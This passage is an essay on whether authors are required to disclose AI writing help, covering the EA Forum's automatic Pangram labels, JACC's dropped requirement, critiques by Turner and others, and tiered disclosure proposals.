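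A detector can expose only some lies about how a text was written. If an author says that she used no model and the detector flags every paragraph, readers have reason to doubt her. If she says that the argument is hers and the model edited it, the same flags are what we would expect if she were telling the truth. Her drafts or chat records could support her, but the published wording can't. A detector therefore can't check the statements that would help readers most, which are about whose claims and reasons the text contains.

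### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

On 3 July 2026 the EA Forum stopped requiring authors to disclose their use of models. It now runs Pangram on every post and labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves it unlabelled. Authors may still explain how they used a model. Comments and short posts get no automatic label.

The moderators had seen manual disclosure fail. Some authors added unnecessary disclosures when they hadn't used a model or had used it only for research. Others claimed to have substantially edited low-effort generated posts. The moderators were already using Pangram to settle doubtful cases and had found it "remarkably accurate", though they give no error rate. As a precaution, they use broad bands instead of exact scores and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little model text go unlabeled. Authors who disagree with a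 label can appeal to the moderators.

The change largely solves the compliance problem, since authors no longer decide whether a post gets a label. It also removes the explanatory paragraph at the top of each post, which several readers had complained about. However, authors can see the label on a draft, which is a courtesy to honest authors but also lets anyone reword a generated post until the label disappears.

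Readers can't tell from the labels whether an author has thought through the reasoning in a text. When disclosure was still manual, one user pointed out that someone could follow a chatbot's faulty reasoning and write it up in their own words, while someone else could check every step and let the model do the drafting. Under the new system, only the careful author's text gets a label. Another user replied that he wanted to know whether he was talking to a person without an AI in between, and that other readers could judge the quality of the research. A label based on wording gives him nearly the information he wants.

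### The case against mandatory disclosure

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) went further in 2026 and decided that authors needn't disclose help with writing at all. The American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* (2024) had mentioned JACC as a journal that required such disclosure.

Harlan Krumholz, JACC's editor-in-chief, explained the decision in an editorial. In *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*, the radiologist Cademartiri (2026) summarises the central distinction between AI used for writing, which is a tool, and AI used to conduct research, which is a method that authors must report. Authors answer for the paper in either case. Cademartiri agrees, but doubts that anyone can consistently separate minor editing from substantial rewriting. He adds that models help researchers whose first language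 isn't English, and that requiring them to disclose this help burdens them for seeking a fluency that native speakers already have.

Turner (2026) requires his students to disclose AI use, and in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* he makes the strongest case he can against disclosure rules, including his own. He thinks they are impossible to enforce, because a detector can't tell whether someone got an argument from a model and then wrote every sentence alone. Dishonest authors can therefore leave the disclosure box empty, so only honest ones have to explain themselves.

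Turner also argues that disclosure creates suspicion whatever the author says. A reviewer who reads that AI helped will be wary before starting the paper, and one who reads that it didn't may suspect a lie. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, describes a similar dilemma. An author may worry that disclosing AI use will lower a polished manuscript's score, but also that a journal will ask why she didn't use AI if her English is awkward.

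Turner cites a study in which readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped, though he admits the study wasn't about peer review. Results from AI reviewers suggest the opposite for modest help, but they don't show how people would react.

His last argument is that the rules will become outdated. A disclosure of spellchecking in a paper from the 1990s would look silly now. Help with writing ranges in small steps from fixing a typo to shortening a sentence, reorganising paragraphs, tightening an argument and suggesting one, and reasonable people will draw the line at different points. Once nearly all writing involves some help, readers will learn even less from a yes-or-no statement than they do today.

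### Replies from those who would keep it

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wants authors to disclose AI use, though it accepts that enforcement is weak. Its *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask whether and how authors used AI, and warns that authors may not admit it. Disclosure can still inform readers about the authors who comply, as long as nobody treats a missing disclosure as proof that an author didn't use AI.

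Others blame the low compliance on vague rules. *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, by Bradford, quotes Glynn, a critic of He and Bu's conclusions. Glynn wants publishers to drop exemptions such as the one for "light editing", because its limits are unclear, and to retract clear cases of improper use faster. But without exemptions, authors would have to report even a corrected comma, and the EA Forum has already had trouble with needless disclosures.

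Asking for detail only where it matters seems more promising. Aldawsari's *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes requirements that rise with the risk a use poses. Mohapatra and Pruthi would survey researchers on how necessary disclosure is for each task, then make it mandatory for a hypothesis that a model proposed, recommended for a drafted section and optional for polishing. This addresses much of Turner's worry about ageing, since a conference can repeat the survey and move a task to another group. It also treats the origin of ideas as more important than the choice of words.

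Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of translation until the review is over, because they may reveal that a researcher isn't a native speaker, and reviewers may hold that against her. They also point out that disclosure can help honest authors. If a detector later flags an author's text as breaking a rule, her earlier statement is evidence of what she did.

The argument from responsibility is harder to answer. In *A Costly Misdiagnosis*, Stefanacci would replace the question "Did you use AI?" with whether authors can defend everything they have signed. This answerability test covers most of what matters in a research paper. Readers of a heart study want to know whether the data support the conclusion, and how the authors wrote a sentence in the discussion seldom affects that.

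JAMA, another leading medical journal, treats opinion pieces differently. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA's August 2026 guidance keeps disclosure specific and mandatory, and says that authors should not use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor, which need human insight. Dana could pass Stefanacci's test on the paragraph about exams because she asked a librarian, but readers still wouldn't know that exams were never her own reason.
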